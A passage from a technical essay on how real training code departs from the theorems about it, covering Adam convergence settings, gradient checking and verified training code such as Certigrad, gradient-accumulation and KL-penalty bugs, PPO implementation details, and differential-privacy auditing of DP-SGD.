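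### Choosing the settings before or after the problem

Adam trains many models even though it can fail at its standard settings. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those settings. In practice, a team starts with a problem and tunes the settings to it. Zhang and colleagues proved that Adam converges in that order if β₂ is large enough for the problem and β₁ < √β₂. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity.

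Convergence here means getting close to a point where the gradient is zero. Adam reaches such a point exactly only if every batch's gradient is also zero there. Otherwise it stays in a neighbourhood, which shrinks as β₂ approaches 1.

An expanded version, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, states how large β₂ must be:

β₂ ≥ 1 − (a constant) · (1 − β₁ⁿ) / n⁵

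where n is the number of batches that make up the dataset. Suppose the constant is 1 and n is 1,000, which is small for a language model. Then β₂ has to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, a value that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. Real runs use 0.95 or 0.999, so they almost certainly fall outside the region where the theorem applies. That doesn't put them in the region where Adam provably diverges. The threshold is a sufficient condition, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it is tight.

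The theorem is more useful as a guide to tuning. It implies that smaller batches need a larger β₂, and experiments support this. In results that Zhang and colleagues reproduce for a language model with 1.2 billion weights, the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64, 0.99 at 512 and 0.95 from 2,048 upwards. A team that shrinks its batches to fit on fewer chips but leaves β₂ at 0.95 is therefore using a value that is too low.

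*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) broadens the negative results. It again fixes the settings before choosing the problem, and shows that for every β₁ and β₂ below 1, including those with β₁ ≥ √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. The problem uses the same three-step cycle, with C only slightly above 2. The result extends to AdamW and Muon, two optimisers now used for language models. Adam also fails on a version with the gradients in random order.

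How far C is above 2 matters for judging a real run. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.999, a calculation like the one in the table shows that C has to lie between 2 and about 2.0008, and Adam's average loss is then at most about 0.0005 per step worse than the best possible. A gap this small is enough to refute a general theorem, but it's a weak reason to expect trouble in practice.

Heilman and Mohanty also found gaps in the divergence half of the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The example functions have jumps except at one value of a constant, and one condition seems to rule out some settings that the theorem is supposed to cover. Heilman and Mohanty consider these problems fixable.

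Even when β₁ and β₂ are in the right region, a run's other settings can violate the theorem's assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the step size falls in proportion to 1/√k, where k counts the steps. According to the settings Heilman and Mohanty collected, GPT-3's learning rate instead followed a cosine curve down to 10% of its starting value, and the run clipped any gradient whose norm exceeded 1.0. The analysis doesn't include clipping, which is the same mismatch as in MARS, but here the paper is consistent and the practitioners added the clipping.

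A proof can also apply to a run but give an error bound too large to rule anything out. Several other convergence proofs for Adam give bounds proportional to 1/ε, which is a factor of 100 million at the default ε of 10⁻⁸.

### Settings that change during the run

The settings discussed so far were all chosen in advance, but teams often change settings during large runs. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 chips and published the logbook. The paper, *OPT* (2022), reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures over two months, and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the run) and lowered the learning rate by hand. Early in training it also lowered the threshold for clipping gradients from 1.0 to 0.3, and it tried other changes during the run. The paper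 plots the resulting learning rate as an "empirical" schedule, since the full schedule was known only after the run.

Convergence theorems usually assume step sizes fixed in advance. In this run, the step sizes depended on the recent loss, and returning to a checkpoint discarded stretches of training because they had gone badly. A theorem that allows any starting point can still cover each stretch between interventions, but its bound is only informative if the stretch is long enough. For Adam, the restart has to restore the moment estimates m and v as well as the weights.

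A published loss curve may leave out divergences and restarts, so a reader who sees only the curve and the final learning rate may not be able to tell how close the run came to failing. *Memory³* (2024), which trained a language model with an external memory, restarted with a smaller learning rate after each severe divergence and left the divergences out of its plot. Restarting stopped working at about 3.1 trillion tokens, and that training stage ended there. The next stage, planned for 4 trillion tokens, broke down after about 120 billion.

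Sometimes the planned learning-rate schedule assumes a different run from the one that takes place. *LLM-jp* (2024), a Japanese project, set its schedule for the trillion tokens of data it expected to have eventually, but trained on 270 billion and brought the rate down quickly at the end. In a run like this, only the log shows the rates that the optimiser used, because the configuration file gives the intended schedule.

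Settings also depend on one another, so checking them one at a time can mislead. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) reports machine translation experiments in which training collapsed at a learning rate of 0.30 when the rate took 16,000 steps to warm up to its peak. With 32,000 steps of warm-up, training worked at both 0.30 and 0.50.

### What to record and compare

To compare a run with a theorem, a team needs the following from its logs and code, for each stretch between restarts:

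- The version of the paper, any errata, and the option that the proof actually covers.
- The update rule as coded, including the type of momentum, weight decay and the position of ε. Some papers put ε inside the square root. When v is zero and ε is 10⁻⁸, that makes the denominator 10,000 times larger.
- The step size at every step, with warm-up and changes made by hand.
- β₁, β₂, ε and the batch size, taken together.
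- The clipping threshold, and how often clipping took effect.
- How the program drew its batches. GPT-3's training sampled without replacement, while many theorems assume independent draws, and in privacy proofs this difference can break the guarantee.
- The number of steps, and which weights the team kept: the last ones, an average, or a point chosen at random.
- Each restart, with the checkpoint, the steps thrown away, and whether the optimiser's m and v came back with the weights.

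## Checking that the code computes the stated loss and gradient

Once the proof, the published algorithm and the settings agree, the next step is to check whether the source code computes the right loss and gradient.

Programmers rarely write a whole gradient by hand. Libraries such as PyTorch use automatic differentiation, which breaks the loss into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines those derivatives by the chain rule. But somebody had to write the derivative rule for each elementary operation, and engineers still write gradients by hand for many GPU kernels, the small routines that run on graphics chips.

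### Comparing the gradient with measured slopes

A program can test one entry of the gradient by moving that weight slightly in both directions and measuring how the loss changes:

slope ≈ ( f(w + h) − f(w − h) ) / 2h

This is the finite-difference check. Take the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which Selsam and colleagues use as an example. Suppose a programmer has coded its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). With x = 1 and h = 0.01, the check goes as follows:

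1. Compute softplus at 1.01, which gives 1.320582.
2. Compute it at 0.99, which gives 1.305961.
3. Subtract, and divide by 0.02. The measured slope is 0.731.
4. Run the derivative code at x = 1. It returns 0.269.

The two disagree because the derivative should be eˣ/(1 + eˣ). At x = 0 both formulas give 0.5, so a test there would miss the bug. Testing several random points is safer.

The slope estimate is inaccurate if the step h is too large, because the curve bends between the two points, or too small, because rounding error then dominates the difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven digits, an h of one millionth can put the slope off by several percent, so programmers usually run the check in 64-bit arithmetic.

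Testing every weight of a large model this way would take billions of loss evaluations. A faster test moves all the weights at once in a random direction v and compares the measured slope of the loss with the dot product of the gradient and v. If the loss involves random draws, the program must reuse the same draws in each evaluation, or the noise will hide the slope.

### A wrong loss passes the check

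An error in the loss itself passes this check, as OpenAI's sign flip would have. Selsam and colleagues describe a developer who needs the average of log N(x; 0, 1), the log density of a standard normal distribution, when x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The correct answer is

−½ (σ² + μ² + log 2π)

but the developer makes a slip in the algebra and codes −½ (σ² − μ² + log 2π). At μ = 1, the slope of the coded formula with respect to μ is 1. Automatic differentiation also gives 1, so the check passes. The true slope is −1. If training maximises this quantity, it will push μ away from zero when it should be pulling it in.

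The developer can catch this bug with a second calculation that doesn't use their algebra. They can draw many values of x, average their log densities and compare the average with the code's output. At μ = σ = 1 the average is close to −1.92, while the faulty code returns −0.92.

### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues wanted a computer to check the algebra instead. Their 2017 system, Certigrad, was by their account the first machine-learning system developed using machine-checked proof. They wrote it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker.

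Certigrad trains networks in which some steps draw random numbers, and the weights can affect which numbers are likely. The loss is the average cost over all those draws. Its specification is one equation:

average of bprop(θ, X) = ∇ ( average of cost(X) )

Here θ is the network's weights, X is all the values computed in one random pass through the network, and bprop is the program's gradient procedure. The sampled gradients must be unbiased, as convergence proofs assume.

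If the code is wrong, the proof can't be completed. For the faulty softplus derivative, Lean reduces the claim to 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false. The right-hand side is what the code should have computed. The team first proved a slow, simple version of the gradient procedure correct, then wrote a faster one that reuses intermediate results and proved it equivalent. The faster code was short but had two errors, which the proof exposed.

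The proof also exposed gaps in the specification. The final theorem assumes that the network is well-formed, that certain derivatives and integrals exist, and that the order of differentiation and integration can be swapped. Each model must be shown to meet these conditions, so the team wrote a program to do this and used it on their test model, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct data.

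The trusted base, meaning everything the proof takes for granted, was still large:

- **Mathematical facts.** Certigrad assumes standard properties of real numbers and integrals without deriving them. One false assumption would be enough to ruin everything. For example, x/x = 1 without the condition x ≠ 0 leads to a proof that 0 = 1.
- **Arithmetic.** The theorem is about real numbers, and the program runs on rounded ones.
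- **Matrix operations.** An ordinary C++ library called Eigen does these, and nobody proved that it matches the definitions in Lean.
- **Random numbers.** The proof assumes that each basic sampler produces the distribution it is supposed to.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, Certigrad's loss fell at the same rate as TensorFlow's, and each pass through the data took only 7% longer. The proofs add no running time. But most of the running time is spent multiplying matrices, which Certigrad does with code outside the proof, so much of its speed comes from that code. The experiment also used the optimizer Adam, whose original convergence proof was faulty.

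### Verified training code since Certigrad

In 2020, Tristan and colleagues found a simpler way to reason about programs that use randomness. Their translator rewrites a program as an ordinary function that receives all its random numbers at the start. They used it to prove the textbook result mentioned earlier and a fairness property of a statistical model. Neither proof is about gradient code, and they acknowledge that the translation could make large programs with complicated loops harder to understand.

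In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) trained networks to plan paths that obey rules written in a formal logic. They proved in Isabelle, another proof assistant, that the loss correctly reflects the rule and that their gradient function is the derivative of the loss. They then generated code from these definitions and used it inside PyTorch. This closes the gap that finite differences leave open, at least for one family of losses. They had a practical reason to do this, because they found that the code behind an earlier paper on the same idea differed from that paper's mathematics.

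In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) proved that backpropagation computes the exact derivative, over real numbers, of any network built from operations whose derivative rules have proofs. Those operations include matrix multiplication, convolution, softmax and attention without a mask. The proof for ReLU, a common function with a kink at zero, excludes that point. The proofs do not cover complete GPT-style models, random number generation or GPU kernels. According to the project's page, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the backward pass is Lean code, but on a GPU each operator runs in LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library.

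Full rigour is also slow. In one test, a step in refining a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, which simulated 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean. TorchLean has faster modes, but they rely on arithmetic that Lean can't check.

*Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, the companion project to the book *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, generates the whole training step from Lean, including the loss and the optimiser, so nobody copies formulas into code by hand. The proofs are again about real numbers, and the project relies on the compiler to turn the result into GPU code correctly.

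A valid certificate is useless if its conditions can never hold. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) presents a tool that returns a derivative, a proof, and the conditions under which the proof applies. The tool handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, though only functions of one variable. For one of the 500, the conditions required a product containing 84 + (−84) to be nonzero, so the theorem was true but applied to no input.

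Several projects are trying to verify GPU kernels, many of them written by AI systems. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) have an AI agent prove that a kernel matches its specification over floating-point numbers, under a stated list of assumptions. *LARK* (2026) describes a similar system that issues a certificate only if Lean accepts the proof. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels, and a Native Blackwell Backward* (2026) relies on tests, comparing gradient kernels with slower, more precise versions. Its kernels pass, but only for a narrow range of shapes and with a loose tolerance.

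None of these projects covers the complete training code of a large language model, so for now a team training one has to rely mostly on tests. Two errors in popular libraries show which tests are worth running.

### The gradient-accumulation error

A large batch may not fit in a chip's memory. Gradient accumulation gets around this by splitting the batch into smaller ones, computing a gradient for each, and combining the gradients before updating the weights. The result should be the same gradient as processing the whole batch at once.

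The usual loss for a language model is an average over tokens. Many programs took the average within each small batch and then averaged the averages, which is correct only if the small batches all have the same number of tokens. If one batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3 and the other has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1, the average over tokens is 1.2, but these programs would compute 2.

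| Method | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | (10 × 3 + 90 × 1) / 100 | 1.2 |
| Average of the two averages | (3 + 1) / 2 | 2.0 |

In the second row, each token has a weight of 1/20 in the short batch and 1/180 in the long one. A token in the short batch therefore counts nine times as much in both the loss and the gradient.

In October 2024, Daniel Han of Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, published an analysis of the error, and Hugging Face corrected its widely used Transformers library. The corrected code sums the losses of all tokens and divides once, by the total number of tokens.

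A gradient check would have passed the old code, which correctly differentiated a loss that nobody had chosen. That loss also depended on how the program grouped the data, so two teams with the same data and settings could have minimised different losses just because one had chips with less memory. Tests with sequences of equal length would have passed too. The test that works is to process one batch of uneven sequences whole and then in pieces, and compare the gradients. (The same mistake can occur when a program splits a batch across chips.)

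The correction makes accumulation match a large batch, but the gradient is still slightly biased, and convergence theorems assume it is unbiased. The number of tokens varies from step to step, so a token counts for more in a step with few tokens. Dividing by a constant instead of each step's token count would make the gradient exactly unbiased for the average over the whole dataset.

### A KL penalty with the right value and the wrong gradient

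Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found a subtler error in code for reinforcement learning. As in the account of the 2019 run, let π be the policy in training and ρ the reference policy. The KL penalty is based on

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y)/ρ(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible text y. That is far too many to add up, so programs draw texts from π and average log(π(y)/ρ(y)). This gives the right value on average. The natural next step is to put the estimate in the loss and let automatic differentiation find the gradient, but that gradient is wrong.

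The weights affect the divergence in two ways, because they change both the logarithm and how often the model produces each text. The product rule gives a term for each:

∇KL = Σ ∇π(y) · log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) + Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y)

In the second sum, π(y) · ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y). Probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and the first sum is the entire gradient. But automatic differentiation treats the sampled texts as fixed, so it computes only the second sum. The logged divergence is correct, but the penalty adds noise to the training and has no other effect on average.

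A model with two possible outputs is small enough to check by hand. If π gives them probabilities p = 0.8 and 1 − p = 0.2, and ρ gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.193 and its slope with respect to p is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Differentiating the sampled estimate gives 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the first output and −1/0.2 = −5 for the second. Their average under π is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0 rather than 1.386.

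Two other estimates are also in use, and the same calculation works for them:

| Estimate from one sample | Average value (correct: 0.193) | Average slope (correct: 1.386) |
|---|---|---|
| log(π/ρ) | 0.193 | 0 |
| log(π/ρ) + ρ/π − 1 | 0.193 | 1.875 |
| ½ (log(π/ρ))² | 0.172 | 1.386 |

The second estimate is popular because it is less noisy, but its slope, 1.875, is that of KL(ρ‖π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. This divergence also pulls the model towards ρ, but when training combines it with a reward, the formula in the account of the 2019 run no longer gives the best policy. The third estimate has the right slope but the wrong value.

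Tang and Munos name two open-source libraries that such errors may affect, TRL and Open Instruct, and they found the same design in the pseudocode for GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1. They call it a bug, while a concurrent paper by Yifan Zhang and colleagues discusses the swapped divergence as a design choice. Either way, a theorem about KL(π‖ρ) doesn't cover a run that penalises something else.

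One remedy is to put the penalty log(π/ρ) in the reward, as the method in OpenAI's 2019 paper did. Reinforcement learning multiplies the reward by ∇log π(y), which produces the missing first sum. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss therefore changes its gradient, even if the programmer also changes the sign. The remedy must also account for whole texts, because a program that handles each token separately ignores the effect of one token on the divergence at later tokens. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives another unbiased gradient estimator, designed to have less noise.

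The error matters more when the policies are further apart. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics with a weak penalty, the swapped and correct versions gave similar results, because the two divergences are nearly equal when the policies are close. They also trained an 8-billion-weight model to imitate one with 70 billion weights. These policies start far apart, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence while the swapped one made little progress.

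*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two estimates in both the loss and the reward. Putting log(π/ρ) in the loss made some runs unstable. Putting the less noisy estimate in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength tested. The other two combinations trained stably. Of these, log(π/ρ) in the reward, the only unbiased combination of the four, produced more accurate models. With a Qwen model of 7 billion weights and a penalty strength of 0.05, its scores were on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training subject. With a Llama model, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Even this combination is unbiased only when the samples come from the current model, and large runs often use samples from a slightly older copy.

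All of these gradients would pass a finite-difference check that reuses the same samples, because that check also holds the texts fixed. The right test is a toy problem like the one above, with so few outputs that a program can calculate the exact gradient and compare it with the average of many sampled gradients. Certigrad's specification would also have caught the error, because it requires the average sampled gradient to equal the gradient of the average loss. TorchLean's theorem would not have, because it covers a fixed computation with no random draws.

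### When the gains come from outside the algorithm

Code can also contain useful features that the stated algorithm lacks. A well-known case is PPO, the method OpenAI used in its 2019 run. PPO succeeded TRPO, and both are designed to keep any single update from changing the policy too much. TRPO limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and it approximates a procedure that provably never makes the policy worse. PPO uses a simpler method called clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action beyond a set range, typically 20% either way.

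*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), by Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from details of the standard PPO code, although clipping had seemed to be the reason PPO tended to score higher. The code also rescaled rewards, normalised the model's inputs, chose the initial weights in a particular way and lowered the learning rate over time. Engstrom and colleagues ran both methods with and without such details on simulated robots that were learning to walk. PPO without the details did about as well as plain TRPO, and adding them to TRPO brought its scores close to PPO's or above them. Removing only clipping from PPO left its scores about the same.

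Clipping may not be enough, because the old and new policies are identical at the start of each round of updates. Every ratio is then 1, so clipping has no effect on the first step, however large that step is.

A theorem about PPO as published might still apply to the full code, depending on which implementation details the code adds. A theorem that allows any starting point covers a special choice of initial weights, and some theorems allow or even require a falling learning rate. Reward rescaling is harder to accommodate because the code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread. The reward function therefore keeps changing during training, while theorems usually assume a fixed one.

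Even if the theorem applies, it may not explain why the method works well. A guarantee that the gradient eventually reaches zero could hold for PPO with or without the extra details, so it can't explain the difference in their scores. To find out what the published algorithm contributes, a team has to run it without the extras, as Engstrom and colleagues did.

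## Privacy proofs, where a broken guarantee can be measured

Differential privacy sets a provable numerical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person's record. Unlike most guarantees about training, this limit can be tested on the finished model. If an attacker learns more than the limit allows, the theorem doesn't describe the run. Researchers have carried out such attacks on real training code, so privacy provides the best measurements of how far a run departs from its proof.

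### How private training works

The standard way to train a network with an (ε, δ) guarantee, in which a smaller ε means stronger privacy, is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a random batch. Every example enters with the same small probability, independently of the others.
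2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, and clip it to a maximum length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.

After the last step, a program called an accountant combines the privacy cost of all the steps into one ε for the chosen δ.

Clipping ensures that one example can change the sum by at most C. The noise has to be proportional to this maximum change, called the sensitivity. The random batches also help, because an attacker can't tell which steps used a given example. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) notes that simply adding up the ε of every step gives totals far above 10,000 for accurate networks, while better accounting methods prove values below 10 for the same algorithm.

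### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

Suppose an attacker receives a trained model and has to guess whether one particular record was in the training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker answers yes when the record was there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker answers yes when it wasn't. Let D′ be the dataset with the record, D the dataset without it, and A the set of models that get a yes. Since the guarantee holds for any set of outcomes, it holds for A:

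P(M(D′) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D) ∈ A) + δ

The probability on the left is the TPR, and the one on the right is the FPR. Rearranging gives

(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε

so ε must be at least the natural logarithm of the left-hand side. If that lower bound is above the ε in the proof's conclusion, the guarantee is false for this code. Testing code in this way is called privacy auditing. It works whatever the cause of the fault, because the auditor needs only the trained models.

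If an attacker answered yes to a single model and happened to be right, the observed FPR would be zero and the lower bound infinite. To allow for such luck, auditors use a lower confidence bound on the TPR and an upper confidence bound on the FPR in the formula.

### The batch-size bug

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that Timothy Stevens and colleagues had published with open-source code that year. The variant clips each layer's inputs and error signals instead of the finished gradients. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the code trained a network to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 and a δ of 10⁻⁵.

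The auditors took a digit from the test set, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST alone and another 100,000 on MNIST plus this image. In their attack, they guessed that a model had trained on the image if its loss on the image was below 2.64. They had chosen the image and the threshold using about 28,000 other models, which they discarded so that the choice couldn't bias the result.

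| Training data | Yes answers per 100,000 models | Confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | 4,922 | at least 4,491 |
| Without the image | 174 | at most 274 |

Putting the bounds into the formula gives

(0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274 ≈ 16.4

and the logarithm of 16.4 is about 2.80, so Tramèr and colleagues report an ε above 2.79. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only e^0.21, or 1.23. With 274 false positives, that would permit at most 339 true positives, and there were at least 4,491. The chance that the confidence bounds are wrong is below one in ten billion. A much smaller audit would also have worked: 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics chip, were enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

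Tramèr and colleagues then traced the cause to the code, which used the wrong sensitivity. The loss was an average over a batch of 4,096 examples, so each example's error signal was 4,096 times smaller than it would have been on its own. The code clipped this smaller signal, then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 to account for the averaging. But because the averaging came before the clipping, it did not change the clipping limit, and the noise was 4,096 times too small.

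Suppose a batch has four examples, the clipping limit is 1, and one example has a gradient of length 8. If the program clips and then averages, the gradient shrinks to 1 and contributes 0.25 to the average. If the program divides by four and then clips, the gradient shrinks to 2 and then to 1, so it contributes 1. Noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 0.25 is therefore four times too small when the program divides first.

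The measured value of 2.79 is probably far below the true ε. In the usual accounting for Gaussian noise, the privacy loss from each step grows with the square of the ratio of sensitivity to noise, so a 4,096-fold increase in that ratio multiplies the loss by about 17 million. The attack used only each model's loss on one image and detected a small part of the leakage.

Nothing about the training looked wrong, because too little noise makes a model more accurate. This model beat the previous state of the art by a factor of 30. A bug in ordinary training usually makes the results worse, which gives somebody a reason to investigate. In private training, a surprisingly good result is also a reason to check the noise. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match the theory, which makes the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two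 very similar mistakes in other privacy code.

One line of code would have caught it. If each of the |B| examples in a batch can change the batch gradient g by at most s, then

‖g‖ ≤ |B| · s

In the faulty code, the product of the clipping limits was 0.01, so s was 0.01/4,096 and no layer's batch gradient should have been longer than 0.01. The actual gradients were longer, so the check failed. With the correct s of 0.01, the limit on the batch gradient's length is 40.96, and the check passes. The check needs no attack or extra models, but it can miss a wrong s because the gradients in a batch point in different directions and partly cancel.

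### Shuffled batches and a proof about random ones

DP-SGD also has a well-known mismatch between its proof and common practice, which people accepted for years. The proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently, so batch sizes vary and an example may appear in several batches or none. Most training code shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal batches, so each example appears exactly once per pass.

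Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD in a 2016 paper, wrote that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis". Shuffling is convenient because fetching random examples is slow when the data don't fit in memory, and because much training software and some chips require fixed-size batches or work best with them. Most people who shuffled reported the ε proved for Poisson sampling, assuming the difference was negligible.

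Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that it can be very large. They analysed a simplified form of DP-SGD in which the attacker sees the noisy total of every batch, as the standard proof also allows. Their example uses two datasets that differ in one record. That record adds +1 to its batch's total in one dataset and is blank in the other, where it adds 0. Every other record adds −1.

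With shuffling, all the batches have the same size b, so without noise every total is −b except for the batch that holds the special record. Add b to every total. The attacker now has a list of numbers scattered around 0, with one number somewhere in it that is centred on 2 if the record is +1 and on 1 if it is blank. Take 10,000 batches and a σ of 0.5, and let the attacker answer "+1" if any number in the list is above 3:

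- If the record is +1, this happens about 2.28% of the time, nearly always because of the special batch.
- If the record is blank, it happens about 0.0042% of the time.

With δ = 10⁻⁶, the ratio is about 548, so ε is at least 6.3. The Poisson proof gives an ε below 1.96 for the same settings. Chua and colleagues raised the lower bound for shuffling to 10.994 by choosing the best threshold. Without shuffling, ε is about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy here. One record can multiply the probability of an outcome by about 7 at the Poisson ε and by almost 60,000 at the shuffling ε.

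Poisson sampling protects the special record better than shuffling does because the other records give the attacker no information about where it is. With 10,000 steps, Poisson sampling also leaves the record out of every batch about 37% of the time, whereas shuffling always puts it in one.

The gap in ε between Poisson sampling and shuffling depends on the settings. With a σ of 1.3, the Poisson proof gives an ε below 0.031, while the ε for shuffling is above 0.26. When ε is large, shuffling can be more private than Poisson sampling. A team therefore can't correct a published ε by multiplying it by a standard factor.

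*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle et al., 2024) audited 101 combinations of settings from two papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The image paper stated that it shuffled the data but reported ε values computed for Poisson sampling. The language-model paper didn't mention shuffling, but its code used PyTorch's ordinary data loader, which shuffles. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the audit measured a substantially larger ε than the reported one. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

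| Dataset | Noise σ | Reported ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 0.82 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

These measurements don't show that the released models leak this much. Annamalai and colleagues made them on a simplified mechanism in which the attacker controls every gradient. This is a fair test of the guarantee, which is supposed to hold for any attacker and any data, but nobody would train a useful model that way. They also audited actual training of a small image classifier with a reported ε of 1. When the attacker could insert one gradient into each batch, they measured an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 examples but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000.

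A shuffling bug can increase privacy loss further. Some programs split the data into batches and then shuffle only the batches, so the same examples always stay together. Annamalai and colleagues found this order in 290 public code files, or 2.6% of those they compared, all related to non-private training. In private training with a reported ε of 0.1, they measured an ε of 1.00 with the bug and 0.09 without it.

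The mismatch can be removed by proving a theorem about shuffling or by changing the code to match the existing proof. Nobody has a tight proof for shuffling, and the known upper bounds are often no better than those for unshuffled data. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, therefore changed the code. Their program draws Poisson batches and makes them all the same size by dropping examples from any batch above a maximum and padding smaller ones with dummy examples that have no effect.

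Dropping examples is a new departure from the proof, so they extended the proof to cover it. Let T be the number of steps and Ψ the probability that a batch exceeds the maximum. The guarantee still holds if δ increases by

T · (1 + e^ε) · Ψ

which a team can make as small as it likes by raising the maximum. On a dataset of about 46 million online advertisements, this method performed about as well as shuffling with the same noise. It needs some extra computing to prepare the batches, but the reported ε then applies to the code that ran.

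Most implementations still shuffle the data but report privacy guarantees calculated for Poisson sampling, according to Ertan and van Dijk's *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026). The paper lists newer methods that aim to be as practical as shuffling and nearly as easy to analyse as Poisson sampling. One of these, Balls-and-Bins, assigns each record to a random batch independently of the others.

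Ertan and van Dijk also prove that better sampling can't remove the need for noise. For one shuffled pass of M steps, some attacker can distinguish the two datasets fairly well if σ is below 1/√(2 ln M). With 10,000 steps, the threshold is 0.23, and below it an attacker can keep both error rates to about 27%, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar limit holds for Poisson sampling.

### Which planted bugs an audit catches

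The audit of Backpropagation Clipping needed many models because each one gave only one yes-or-no result. Nasr and colleagues get much more information from each run by observing every update. Their auditor inserts a canary, an artificial gradient that is zero in all but one coordinate, and measures how far each noisy update points in the canary's direction. After rescaling, the measurements have mean 0 without the canary and mean 1 with it, and the noise gives them a standard deviation of σ.

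The auditor also uses the fact that the noise should be Gaussian. Suppose σ is 1 and the auditor answers yes to any measurement above 0.5. Both error rates are then about 31%, and the formula (TPR − δ)/FPR gives an ε of at least 0.81. But two Gaussian curves that overlap this much must have σ = 1, and a single step with that noise has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The formula alone would reach 4.4 only with a threshold so extreme that the auditor would need a huge number of measurements. In one comparison, the Gaussian method was accurate with 1,000 measurements, while the older method needed 100 million. Two training runs can supply enough measurements for the Gaussian method.

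Nasr and colleagues planted three bugs in DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 1.27 and tried several auditing methods on each. "Standard formula" in the table covers the usual confidence bounds and a Bayesian version.

| Planted bug | Standard formula | A 2022 method by Fred Lu and colleagues | Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping the average, not each example | caught | caught | caught, with ε above 35 |
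| Only 100 possible noise vectors | missed | caught | caught |
| Noise slightly too small, true ε of 1.57 | missed | missed | caught |

Clipping the average gradient is an easy mistake to make because ordinary training often does it to keep updates stable. A single example can then change the whole update. All the methods detected the bug, but the older ones gave values of ε below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained.

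The bug with 100 noise vectors came from a random-number seed that could take only 100 values. The official DP-SGD example for JAX, Google's numerical library, once contained a similar error, reusing a seed when adding noise to different groups of weights.

Noise that is slightly too small is the hardest error to detect, and it is the most likely result of a mistake about batch size or how several machines share the work. The older methods missed it even when the true ε was 2.17 and the claimed ε was 1.27.

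The Gaussian method can also miss bugs. It audits one step at a time and puts the canary into every batch it tests, so it doesn't check how the program chooses its batches. Nasr and colleagues expect it to miss a biased sampling method, and for the same reason it would pass code that shuffles the data but reports the ε for Poisson sampling.

### Record and replay

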